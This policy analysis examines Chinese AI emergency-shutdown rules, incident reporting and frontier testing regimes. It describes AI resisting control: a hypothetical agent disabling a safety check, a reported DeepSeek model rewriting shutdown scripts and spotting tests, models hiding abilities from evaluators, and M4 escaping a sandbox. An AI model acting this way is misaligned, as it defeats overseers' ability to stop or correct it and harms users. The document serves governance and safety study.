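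Companies, governments and AI systems all have drawbacks as the party that controls a shutdown. A company might delay because it would lose money and customers. A government might use the power to favour certain businesses or control information, as the 虎嗅网 article on the bill warns. That concern is especially relevant in China, where the CAC, an obvious candidate for the role, already polices online speech. Another AI could react faster than either, and 虎嗅网's essay on Astra suggests that weaker but more trustworthy models may have to supervise stronger ones. But a supervising model might share the blind spots of the model it supervises.

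The article on the bill recommends clear triggers, a review procedure, safeguards against abuse and independent audits, no matter who holds the power to shut down an AI system. The Chinese clauses have none of these yet. A regulator who wanted to stop a runaway agent at night would first have to reach someone at the company who could shut it down, and the clauses don't require companies to keep such a person on duty.

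## What happens when an AI incident becomes an emergency?

When an AI system causes serious harm in China, the company that runs it has to judge how bad the incident is, contain it, tell the authorities and repair the damage. The rules and guidance for doing this are spread across several documents. TC260 has drafted a standard for grading the risk of AI applications and published a voluntary guide to emergency response. The CAC has binding rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, and the central government has a national plan for emergencies of every kind. The drafters seem to have had mostly ordinary failures and attacks in mind, so these documents are awkward to apply to an AI that resists human control.

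Suppose a company in Wuhan offers the public an agent that pays household bills, and two million people use it. The company has to think about emergencies well before anything goes wrong.

### Grading the application

In the third edition of its Framework, TC260 proposes grading AI risks by application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of use, then choosing countermeasures to match each grade. The first appendix contains the grading principles. TC260 also released a draft national standard on classifying and grading AI applications on 15 July 2026. It is taking comments until 13 September 2027, so a final version is unlikely before late 2027.

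According to China Briefing, a business information site, a company using the draft standard would first describe its application in three ways:

- **Scenario:** where people use it, such as in finance or healthcare.
- **Task:** what it does, such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something autonomously.
- **Intelligence:** how capable and autonomous it is.

Scale of use is one of the Framework's dimensions but not one of these three attributes. It could still affect the grade, because a fault that reaches two million people usually does more harm than one that reaches 200.

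The company would then consider how likely each risk is and how severe its effects would be. The five levels are low, general, relatively serious, major and extraordinarily major. An appendix lists risks in five domains, and the table shows how the Wuhan company might rate its worst risk in each. The ratings are invented.

| Domain | Worst risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber systems | An attacker takes over the agent and uses its stored passwords | Major |
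| Information | The agent leaks addresses and account numbers | Relatively serious |
| Physical world | A family loses its heating because the agent missed a bill | General |
| Cognition and derivative risks | Users stop checking what they pay for | Low |
| Ethics | The agent serves older users badly | General |

The application's overall grade is its highest risk rating, so it is "major", the fourth of the five levels. Averaging the ratings on a scale of one to five would give 2.4, which would almost hide the danger from the stored passwords. The rule also gives the company a good reason to work on its worst risk first, because reducing the others can't improve the overall grade while one risk remains "major". If the company stopped storing passwords and the cyber rating fell by one level, the overall grade would fall too.

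Loss of control is hard to grade this way because nobody has a reliable estimate of its probability. A company that considers it almost impossible could give it a low rating, however severe its effects would be. CAICT reasoned similarly when it ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority.

The grades don't trigger any legal duties yet. China Briefing thinks applications with high grades could later face stricter filing, assessment or licensing rules. It also expects that companies will have to reassess an application when it changes, for example if the Wuhan agent gained the power to move users' savings.

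### What TC260's emergency guide recommends

An incident level describes how much harm a particular event is doing, unlike a risk grade, which describes what could go wrong. TC260 covers incidents in a separate guide on emergency response for generative AI services. The final version is dated 15 September 2025, the day TC260 released the second edition of the Framework, and TC260 published it on 22 September.

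TC260 divides incidents into ten categories, including content security breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). It took the categories from a 2023 national standard on cybersecurity incidents in general (LexisNexis China, *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard*, 2025). Neither summary mentions a category for loss of control, and a general cybersecurity standard is unlikely to include one. The company would probably have to classify an agent that disobeyed instructions by what it did, for example as a data incident if it deleted customer records. Officials counting cases of AI resisting human control would then have to search several categories.

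Incidents have four levels of severity, based on the importance of the affected service and data, the business losses and the harm to society. The December 2024 draft called them "general", "moderate", "severe" and "particularly severe", according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security emergency*. Level 1 is the worst. *China's New AI Safety Guide Targets Emergency Response for Generative AI* (Werner, 2024) gives the example of a manipulated model or harmful content that disrupts public safety.

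The emergency response has four stages. The fullest English summary is Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*.

To prepare for incidents, the company writes a plan for each category and level, sets up a response team, trains its staff and runs drills. It also maintains keyword lists, strengthens its defences against attacks and arranges outside help.

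**Monitoring and early warning.** The company decides what to watch, analyses the data and sets up automatic alerts.

To handle an incident, the response team assesses it, activates the right plan, investigates, deals with the problem, restores the service and tests it. The 2024 draft included suspending the service as one possible response.

**Review and improvement.** The company evaluates what happened, runs simulations and records the lessons.

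Suppose the Wuhan company installs an update at 1:00 a.m. on the first of the month, when many bills are due. Some banks are slow to confirm payments. The agent treats these payments as failed and pays again from another account the user has saved. A safety check blocks the duplicates, so the agent switches the check off to finish its job. It is soon making 5,000 duplicate payments a minute, averaging 200 yuan each, for a total of a million yuan of users' money every minute.

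The company might not notice the problem at first. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that TC260 recommends automated real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. That monitoring would catch the problem only if it covered the agent's payments as well as its messages.

A bank's fraud team finally calls at 1:30. The response team activates its plan and stops the agent at 1:50, after 250,000 duplicate payments worth 50 million yuan. The team then has to ask the banks to reverse the payments, restore the previous version of the agent, turn the safety check back on and test everything before restarting the service.

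The drafters seem to have had quite different incidents in mind. Werner describes worked examples in the 2024 draft that involve biased content, false information and misleading medical advice. Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) also presents the final guide mainly as a tool for controlling content, though it notes that the guide covers cyberattacks. The basic steps would still be useful in Wuhan, because a company with a trained team and an up-to-date list of contacts at each bank would lose less money than one without them.

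In August 2026, MIIT and a Chinese partner also submitted a revised text for guidelines on managing generative AI security incidents to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that sets international standards (ITU, *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI*, 2026).

### Who has to be told, and how quickly?

TC260's guide recommends immediate reporting for incidents at Level 3 and above, which presumably means every level except the mildest. The CAC's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025, set the binding deadlines. These rules apply to anyone who owns or manages a network in China or provides services through one.

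The rules don't mention AI, but their definition of an incident is broad enough to cover incidents involving it. Harm to networks, data or business applications can count whether it comes from an attack, a human error or a software defect, if it also negatively affects the country, society or the economy. The Wuhan company therefore can't avoid reporting an incident just because it wasn't hacked.

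An incident is "relatively large" if it causes direct losses of at least 5 million yuan, "major" from 20 million and "particularly major" from 100 million, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025). An incident also qualifies for a level if it reaches any one of that level's other thresholds, which cover leaked personal information, cuts to essential services and the spread of illegal content.

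Lawyers disagree about whether companies must report even the mildest incidents, which the rules call "general". Latham & Watkins' *China’s CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* (2025) argues that companies technically must. Morgan Lewis and Woo and Chen (2026), in *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, put the threshold at "relatively large". The translation in China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures* supports the higher threshold because it limits the duty to incidents at the top three levels.

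The table shows the latest permitted times for a major incident, counted from when the organization learns of it.

| Organization | First report | Report to national authorities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of critical information infrastructure | 1 hour, to the department that protects its sector and the police | 30 minutes later | 1.5 hours |
| Central government body | 2 hours, to its own cyberspace office | 1 hour later | 3 hours |
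| Any other network operator | 4 hours, to the provincial CAC office | 1 hour later | 5 hours |

If the authorities haven't designated the Wuhan company as an operator of critical infrastructure, it belongs in the last row. Assuming the duplicate payments count as direct losses, the night goes like this:

- **1:00 a.m.** The agent starts paying bills twice.
- **1:05** Losses reach 5 million yuan, and the incident becomes "relatively large".
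- **1:20** Losses reach 20 million, and it becomes "major".
- **1:30** The bank calls, and the company's four hours begin.
- **1:50** The company stops the agent.
- **5:30** The company's report to the provincial CAC office is due.
- **6:30** The provincial office's report to the national CAC is due.

The national regulator might therefore not hear about the incident until almost five hours after it ended, even if everyone met their deadlines. If nobody had stopped the agent, losses would have reached 100 million yuan at 2:40, nearly three hours before the first report was due. If the company had counted as critical infrastructure, it would have had to report by 2:30, and the national authorities would have known by 3:00.

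These are maximum times, and a sensible company would report sooner. An official in Beijing would not have been much help in stopping the agent. Early reports matter more when several companies use the same faulty model, because the CAC could then warn the others. Four hours is a long time for that purpose, although it is quick by international standards. Zhang and colleagues note that a voluntary European code for AI developers allows two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California allows 24 hours when an AI incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But both sets of rules were written specifically for AI, so their drafters could choose what to ask about AI models.

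The Chinese report has to include the time, place, type and level of the incident, the damage so far and what the company has done about it. It should also cover the likely cause, how things might develop and any help the company needs. If the company doesn't yet know the cause, it can send the basic facts first and add the rest later. Within 30 days of resolving the incident, the company has to submit a full review of the causes, the response, the damage, who was responsible and what it learned.

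A company that reports late or dishonestly faces heavier penalties if serious consequences follow. A company that took reasonable precautions, followed its emergency plan, reduced the harm and reported on time may get a lighter penalty or none. This gives companies a legal reason to prepare the kind of plan TC260 recommends, even though its guide is voluntary.

The rules probably don't cover near misses. For example, a laboratory in Shanghai might not have to report that a model tried to break out of its test environment if an engineer stopped it before it caused harm, even though other developers would badly want to know. Separate rules on network data might help, because they require some companies to report certain security risks within 24 hours. Latham & Watkins says these rules cover defects in network products or services that threaten national security or the public interest. A laboratory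 might still argue that an unreleased model isn't yet a product or service.

The four-hour reporting deadline starts only when the company knows about the incident, so an agent that hid an incident for a week by falsifying its records could delay the report by a week.

### AI in the national emergency plan

These rules come under the national plan for responding to emergencies. The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council published the plan's main contents on 25 February 2025. It was the first new version in nearly 20 years, according to Peking University's Institute of Urban Governance.

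The plan divides emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health events and social security events (Zhengzhou Daily, 2025). Accidents include cybersecurity, network data security and information security incidents, as well as factory, shipping and nuclear accidents. The list of main types does not include AI, but an AI incident could still qualify as an accident if it damaged computer networks, or as a social security event if it disrupted financial markets.

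Elsewhere, the plan lists AI among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". Zhang and colleagues point out that the list also includes earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security. The phrase suggests that the government wants many people to help watch for problems. For AI, that could include users who notice an agent behaving strangely. The CAC already has a hotline, 12387, for reporting cybersecurity incidents.

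Zhang and colleagues take the list as a sign that Chinese authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. The authorities may be doing so, but the list is weak evidence of it. It also includes network data security, and most data leaks are far less destructive than an earthquake. The drafters may have added AI because they were worried about fraud, false information or failures in important services.

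In June 2026, the State Council released a plan to modernize China's emergency system by 2030, with a shift toward "pre-emptive prevention", according to Xinhua's *China issues plan to advance emergency response system modernization during 2026-2030* (2026). The plan's main tasks concern workplace safety and natural disasters.

### Extending the system to frontier AI

Zhang and colleagues argue that China could use its emergency system to prepare for AI catastrophes. They first argued this in late 2025 in *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a paper they later revised and renamed. The two kinds of catastrophe they consider are terrorists using AI to build weapons of mass destruction and an AI that escapes its creators, copies itself and gathers power.

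China's Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into prevention, warning, response and recovery, and TC260's guide has roughly the same four stages. Officials have used the law's system for natural disasters, serious accidents and epidemics. Zhang and colleagues think this gives China a head start, because responsibilities are already clear and the country has experience moving people and resources quickly.

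The table separates the measures that already exist from those that Zhang and colleagues propose.

| Phase | Already in Chinese rules or guidance | Proposed for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Emergency plans, response teams and drills | Safeguards that depend on a model's dangerous abilities; shared warnings among developers; direct channels to the authorities |
| Monitoring and early warning | Automatic alerts; monitoring of inputs and outputs | Regular tests for dangerous abilities; checks by cloud providers for models that are copying themselves |
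| Response and rescue | Steps for handling incidents; reporting deadlines | Suspending access inside the company as well as outside; cutting off computing power |
| Recovery and reconstruction | A review within 30 days; simulations | Investigations that don't assign blame; rehearsals of past incidents and near misses |

Most of the paper is about the first two rows. Zhang and colleagues compare their approach to fire-resistant buildings rather than fire escapes. They mainly propose that developers decide in advance which safeguards to add when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, and that regulators make this a condition of filing. Developers would then not have to invent their response during a crisis.

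The emphasis on prevention makes sense, since some AI catastrophes might be impossible to reverse. But the paper acknowledges that its approach works best for dangers that developers can foresee and measure, and that approach also depends on good tests and on companies keeping their promises. An unexpected danger would reach the response phase with much less preparation, and the proposals for that phase are shorter. One real example in the paper is Google's decision in February 2024 to pause Gemini's ability to generate images of people, which was easy because Google controlled the service and the model wasn't trying to stop it.

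China's incident scale is also poorly suited to catastrophes. Zhang and colleagues expect an AI catastrophe to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. Under the CAC's rules, an incident reaches the top level at 100 million yuan (about $14 million) in damage. The Wuhan agent could have reached that threshold in 100 minutes by paying electricity bills. A far more dangerous event would receive the same label, so officials would need another way to recognize it.

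Investigating without blame conflicts with the existing rules, which require the company's 30-day review to cover who was responsible. An engineer who ignored an early alert might be reluctant to admit it in a document that goes to the regulator. A lighter penalty for prompt reporting may encourage the company to be honest, but it gives the engineer less incentive.

China's response to OpenClaw, an agent that became popular in early 2026, shows how the system handles a slower problem. According to Zhang and colleagues, MIIT's vulnerability database warned in February that the agent might carry out unauthorized operations. In March, CNCERT warned that it could misunderstand its user and delete emails or important business data, and regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. An industry alliance also told organizations to monitor for abnormal behaviour,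 and to shut down and trace any problem they found. The authorities acted before any known disaster, but they had weeks to do so.

### Would a plan for floods work for AI?

The Wuhan agent caused a reportable incident in five minutes, whereas a river usually rises over hours or days, which gives officials time to move people out of the way. Fast-moving AI incidents are more like earthquakes. An earthquake warning may come only seconds before the shaking, so it is most useful to systems that react automatically, such as trains that brake. A fast-moving AI incident likewise calls for a circuit breaker that trips before anyone has contacted the regulator.

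Zhang and colleagues also use earthquakes as a comparison. They want developers to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, much as the China Earthquake Administration monitors seismic activity. Monitoring models is harder because some have detected tests and hidden their abilities, whereas measuring seismic activity doesn't change it.

Location is a bigger problem than speed. The national plan puts local authorities in charge of most emergencies, and a company reports a cybersecurity incident to the office in its own province. The report must also describe how the company is protecting the site. These rules work for the bill-paying agent because the company is in Wuhan and controls the servers.

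Now suppose the agent had copied itself to rented servers in Guizhou, Inner Mongolia and Singapore, and paid for them with its users' money. Each cloud provider would see one new customer who pays on time. None would have suffered any harm, so none would have anything to report, and the provincial offices would have no reason to share information. The Wuhan company could report the copies only if it knew about them. The proposal to have cloud providers look for self-copying models is important because, without it, the authorities might not find out about the emergency.

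Someone would also need the authority to act across provinces. According to AI Safety in China, Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the State Council to have the legal power to temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies. Zhou also wants strict conditions on this power to prevent abuse. Companies would follow such an order, but the copies in Guizhou and Inner Mongolia would keep running until someone found them.

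The copy in Singapore would be outside China's jurisdiction. According to AI Safety in China, a World Internet Conference committee proposed international emergency protocols for such dangers in a November 2025 report. Under these protocols, countries could suspend dangerous experiments and stop the deployment of models once they had identified a catastrophic risk. The CAC organizes the conference, so its officials probably know about the idea.

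Plans for network attacks are a better model for AI emergencies than plans for floods. Like an AI incident, a computer worm can spread within minutes and has no single site, and human attackers change their methods when defenders respond. A capable AI agent might spread as fast as a worm and adapt like a human attacker, so blocking its first route might not be enough.

When this problem occurs in physical machines, emergency workers could locate it more easily, but it could still spread quickly. TC260 warns in the Framework's third edition that one malfunctioning robot in a warehouse, a factory or a group of connected vehicles could set off a chain of failures in the others.

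Much of the existing emergency system would be useful whatever the cause. If an AI incident cut off the power to a city, hospitals would need generators and residents would need heating, as they would after an ice storm. Under the national plan, officials are already meant to expect emergencies that overlap or lead to others. China's experience with disasters would therefore help more with the consequences of an AI emergency than with finding and stopping the AI.

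It may also be hard to tell when the emergency is over. Officials can measure the water level after a flood, but if a model has copied itself, they can shut down every copy they know about and still not be sure they have found them all. The CAC's rules contain no test for when an incident is over, although the 30-day deadline for the final review depends on that date.

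## Must Chinese developers test for dangerous capabilities before release?

As of early December 2026, no Chinese rule in force appears to require developers to test a frontier model for self-replication, deception or autonomous hacking. The mandatory pre-launch review covers content and ordinary security. Tests for more dangerous abilities are voluntary, although several leading companies have become more open about them since August 2026.

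This gap affects emergency shutdown because people must notice a danger before they can stop it. A company that has never tested whether its model can copy itself may not think to look for copies.

### What the official tests cover

A dangerous-capability test measures what a model can do when it tries. To test for self-replication, testers might put a model in an isolated network, give it the files it runs on and the password to a second server, and tell it to start a working copy there. A propensity test measures what a model does without being told to. Testers might give it an ordinary task, announce that they are about to shut it down, and see whether it interferes. The results can differ. For example, a model may be good at deceiving people but rarely do it, or may often try to resist shutdown but do it badly.

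The filing tests do neither, because the 31 risks in the national standard GB/T 45654-2025 concern what a chatbot writes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's current measures mainly target content and security problems rather than catastrophes. They also note that the October 2025 update to the Cybersecurity Law added language on AI risk monitoring and assessment. That language is general and doesn't specify which abilities to test or what result would be too dangerous. China also has a regulation on AI ethics reviews, but it still lacked much of its operational detail in spring 2026, according to AI Safety in China.

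A CAC warning that Concordia AI reported on 10 September 2026 covered both loss of control and the biological risks of AI. But the warning does not require developers to test for these risks, and the filing standard covers neither.

MIIT is developing more tests, but they seem similar to the existing ones. On 13 July 2026, a research centre under the ministry invited companies and experts to help build a benchmark, or standard set of tests, for generative AI safety. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists its six dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. The centre plans to combine automated stress tests with human oversight to reduce made-up answers, data leaks and "jailbreaks" (prompts that get around a model's safety training).

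Loss of control is not one of the six dimensions. "Value alignment" could include how a model reacts to being shut down, but the benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the filing standard. The centre is therefore probably building a better way to run the existing content tests.

CAICT, a government-affiliated institute, has come closer to testing for dangerous capabilities. In November 2025, it published an evaluation of 15 code-writing models from Zhipu (now Z.AI), DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, and rated two of them high risk, according to Zhang and colleagues. One of CAICT's concerns was how often people without professional skills could get complete attack code. This measures how much a model helps a human attacker, not whether it would attack anything on its own.

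### What companies have promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, which the state-backed AI Industry Alliance organized. According to Zhang and colleagues, the companies promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. The tests would include red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and "alignment checks".

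Companies updated the commitments in July 2025 at a session convened by CnAISDA, the network of Chinese AI safety institutions. Five companies signed for the first time. The new text calls for stronger assessment of the risk that people will abuse AI in "frontier fields", which may refer to weapons or cyberattacks.

A company could keep these promises without learning whether its model can escape. The pledges on testing don't define a dangerous result or commit the company to withholding a model that produces one. The 2025 addition is about misuse by people, so it doesn't clearly cover a model that misbehaves on its own.

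### Yellow lines and red lines

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework is much more specific. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety, published it in July 2025 as an example for developers to adopt. Despite the similar name, it is separate from TC260's Framework.

It covers seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation of people, AI research without human control, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. The last four are all ways in which people could lose control. In each area, a yellow line marks an early warning and a red line marks an unacceptable risk. The two lines create three zones:

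| Zone | Position | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below the yellow line | Release the model normally and keep monitoring it |
| Yellow | Between the lines | Strengthen safeguards and control who can use the model |
| Red | Past the red line | Suspend development, release or both |

Suppose a laboratory in Hefei sets its yellow line for self-replication at 5 successes in 50 attempts with instructions from the testers, and its red line at a single success without instructions on a network with normal security. (Both numbers are invented.) The laboratory's spring model never succeeds, so it is in the green zone. The summer model succeeds 12 times with instructions and never without them, so it is in the yellow zone. The laboratory might then cut the model's internet access, limit it to a few trusted customers and test it more often. If the autumn model copied itself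 without instructions, the laboratory would have to stop.

The yellow line gives the laboratory time to prepare. With only a red line, the laboratory would have treated the spring and summer models alike, and it would have had no safeguards ready in the autumn.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a red line against lowering the barriers to obtaining and spreading harmful biological agents. The framework links this red line to question sets such as WMDP-Bio, which tests hazardous knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which tests skills useful in biological research. Such tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but a high score on written questions doesn't prove that a model could guide a beginner through months of laboratory work.

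Developers are also supposed to predict a model's abilities before training it, using scaling laws, which are statistical relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it. They are then supposed to test the model before release and monitor it afterwards. When Shanghai AI Laboratory applied the lines to recent frontier models, all of them fell in the green or yellow zone.

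The two organizations have since published a second version, but neither can make a company follow it. A company that found that its model had crossed a red line would decide for itself whether to release the model.

### The Frontier AI Risk Monitor

Concordia AI also tests other developers' models and publishes the results on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The platform covers cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. It combines benchmarks with red teaming and gives models a Risk Index in each area. The models include the American GPT and Claude families and the Chinese DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax families.

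An early summary, *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, reported that the highest index reached by any model had risen in all four areas over the previous year, by 17% for chemical risks, 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biological risks and 50% for loss of control.

These figures describe the riskiest model so far, not the typical one. If the record for loss of control were 40 and one new model scored 60, the record would rise by 50% even if every other new model scored 20. The record also can't fall, however safe later models become. Trends within individual model families were more varied. GPT and Claude scores stayed low in every area, while DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax scores peaked early and then declined in some areas.

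In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. One reason may be that companies have had more practice with misuse. They can train a model to refuse a request for malware, but it is less obvious how to train it not to resist shutdown in a situation nobody has anticipated.

Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026. On 12 August, it reported that the risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that several models had crossed a key threshold. That rise is far greater than anything in the early summary, but if Concordia AI made the tests harder or changed the scoring in the new version, part of the rise may have come from those changes rather than from the models.

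The platform is useful for comparing companies, but it tests models after their release. If people can already download a model, a warning is too late to keep it off their computers.

### What companies have started to do

By November 2025, at least 12 companies worldwide had a frontier safety framework, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). These frameworks describe how a developer will test for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. None of the leading Chinese companies had published one. DeepSeek had reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking but didn't publish the results.

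Public evidence of testing remained rare in 2026. An October article on Chinese AI by the Russian site SecurityLab reported that nine of 857 releases had a public risk assessment before launch. Companies may have run tests that they kept private, as DeepSeek reportedly did, but outsiders can't check those. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after a visit to the World AI Conference in Shanghai that summer, says that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as compliance rather than a research priority. If so, they have little reason to test for dangers that the rules don't mention.

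The first prominent change came in August 2026, when Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking skills. Z.AI said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). An attacker could use the same skills to find and exploit flaws before anyone fixes them.

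Z.AI therefore released the model in stages and at first held back the weights, the trained parameters that let others run the model. It also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. A Concordia AI researcher said that, to their knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay before (ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)). The weights were public by 22 October, about ten weeks after the announcement. The delay gave software makers some time to fix flaws, but a downloaded copy doesn't automatically include the screening and monitoring.

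In December, MiniMax withheld some abilities from the public version of its flagship model M4 and offered them to a limited group of Chinese research institutions. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the company had found during testing and training that M4 could combine several software flaws to escape from a sandbox, gain higher permissions on an outside machine and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. MiniMax then strengthened its internal security. No rule appears to have required these tests.

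Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have also reportedly announced new restrictions to curb misuse of their models, according to Ma.

### DeepSeek's release policy

DeepSeek went furthest in its written policy. On 3 December 2026, it published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks, covering cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the policy draws on red-line categories from the second version of the Shanghai framework.

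DeepSeek approves each model separately for its own online service and for download. In each risk area, it compares the model with the strongest open-weight model available and with the leading closed models, which people can use only through their developers' services.

| Tier | Ability in a risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
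| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, safeguards, consideration of a phased release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | No release unless the analysis shows a documented safety margin below the red line; committee approval |

Every model intended for download must also be tested without the filters that protect DeepSeek's online service. This makes sense because a person who downloads the weights doesn't get those filters. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

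The tiers depend on what competitors have released. Suppose a new DeepSeek model scores 60 on a hacking test, while the best open-weight model scores 55 and the best closed model scores 80, which puts the new model in L2. If a competitor then releases an open-weight model that scores 65, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs a red-line analysis, although it is as dangerous as before.

This argument is defensible for hacking, because a criminal who can already download a better tool gains little from a worse one. It is much weaker for loss of control, because a second model that resists shutdown can cause its own accidents wherever people run it, even if a more capable model already exists.

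Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned, compares the model with GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol and its own predecessor. The model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models in every area, which would apparently put it in L1 throughout. It had only a limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long periods. But it rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails, and in 12% with them.

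The same model could therefore qualify for the easiest tier and still often resist shutdown. DeepSeek's policy includes propensity tests, so its staff should notice such behaviour, but the tier depends on ability.

Concordia AI found that the model frequently recognized standard shutdown tests as tests, so it might resist shutdown more or less often in real use than these percentages show. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that another Chinese safety group also found that DeepSeek's latest model could disable software meant to shut it down. The behaviour is therefore less likely to be a quirk of one test.

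DeepSeek will also decide for itself whether it has met its own conditions. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that the company's ethics committee has at least seven members from teams such as management, safety, legal affairs and product, and invites outside experts when necessary. The staff who evaluate safety must be independent of those who manage releases. However, the policy relies on expert judgement rather than numerical limits, and DeepSeek doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of a top-tier model's safety margin. If a delay would let a competitor overtake the company, outsiders will have trouble telling whether the committee based its decision on the risk or on commercial pressure.

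### The case for using the filing system

Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks and to require companies to have a frontier safety framework before they can file, which the proposal calls a frontier safety policy. A company would submit its policy with its other documents, and the CAC could refuse a filing number if the policy was missing or the company had ignored it.

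The best argument for the proposal is that China already has an approval process it could use. Companies prepare safety assessments, provincial officials test models, and a public service can't legally launch without approval. The filing standard contains numerical pass marks, so regulators are evidently willing to set them. A company that has to prepare thousands of test questions about politics and discrimination could also prepare a test for self-replication.

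China would have precedents for requiring such policies. California has required large frontier developers to publish and follow them since January 2026, and New York passed a similar law in December 2025. In the European Union, developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with binding rules on the most capable models. The code calls for a safety framework before a model goes on the market, with at least one risk tier for abilities that no current model has reached. Developers who follow the code must also estimate when they might build a model that exceeds their highest tier, which gives the authorities time to prepare.

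### Who would check the results?

A provincial official can easily confirm that a company has submitted a safety policy, but would find it much harder to tell whether the company's tests were any good. A model could score zero on a test of whether it can copy itself because it lacked the ability, because the engineers gave it poor tools, or because it recognized the test and held back, and the company's report would show the same score in each case.

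The gap Asia Society found between technical expertise and regulatory power would be a serious problem here. The United States has begun to address its own gap. Under a June 2026 executive order, developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before release so that it can evaluate the model's hacking abilities, but participation is voluntary.

The CAC could rely on outside testers, as the filing system already allows for content testing. CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI all have relevant experience. But an outside tester that depends on developers for its income may hesitate to fail one. For the DeepSeek evaluation, Concordia AI agreed in advance to a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek had no right to revise or veto the findings. Regulators could make those terms compulsory. They would also need more testers. Concordia AI helped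 write the Shanghai framework, runs the Risk Monitor and evaluated DeepSeek's model, so a gap in its methods could affect all three.

### What would it cost?

Tests of agents can take a lot of computing power, because a model may need hours to complete each attempt. Several people Asia Society met at the Shanghai conference argued that American restrictions on chips leave Chinese laboratories with fewer resources for testing. The argument is convenient for the companies, but it is plausible, because a laboratory with too few chips will be tempted to use them to train its next model rather than for testing.

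Regulators could limit the cost by testing only the most capable models. Most filed services are probably far less capable than frontier models, and a travel assistant that uses a slightly modified version of another developer's model has little need for its own self-replication test. The California law similarly applies only to large frontier developers.

A lack of political support may be a bigger obstacle than money. Asia Society found that Chinese authorities still focus mainly on content, and expects proposals about AI escaping control to make little progress. It sees better prospects for work on cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. If the CAC did add dangerous-capability tests to the filing process, it might start with those risks and leave self-replication and resistance to shutdown for later.

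### Testing before there is a product

Even a strict filing test would come too late for some dangers. MiniMax was still training and evaluating M4, with no public service to file, when it discovered that the model could attack the company's infrastructure.

Regulators would need an earlier checkpoint. The European code suggests lighter tests at "trigger points" during development, such as when training has used a certain amount of computing power or when more people gain access to the model. China could encourage earlier testing by asking companies for the results of such tests when they file. A laboratory that used a model only for its own research still wouldn't be asked for results, because the filing system doesn't cover that use.

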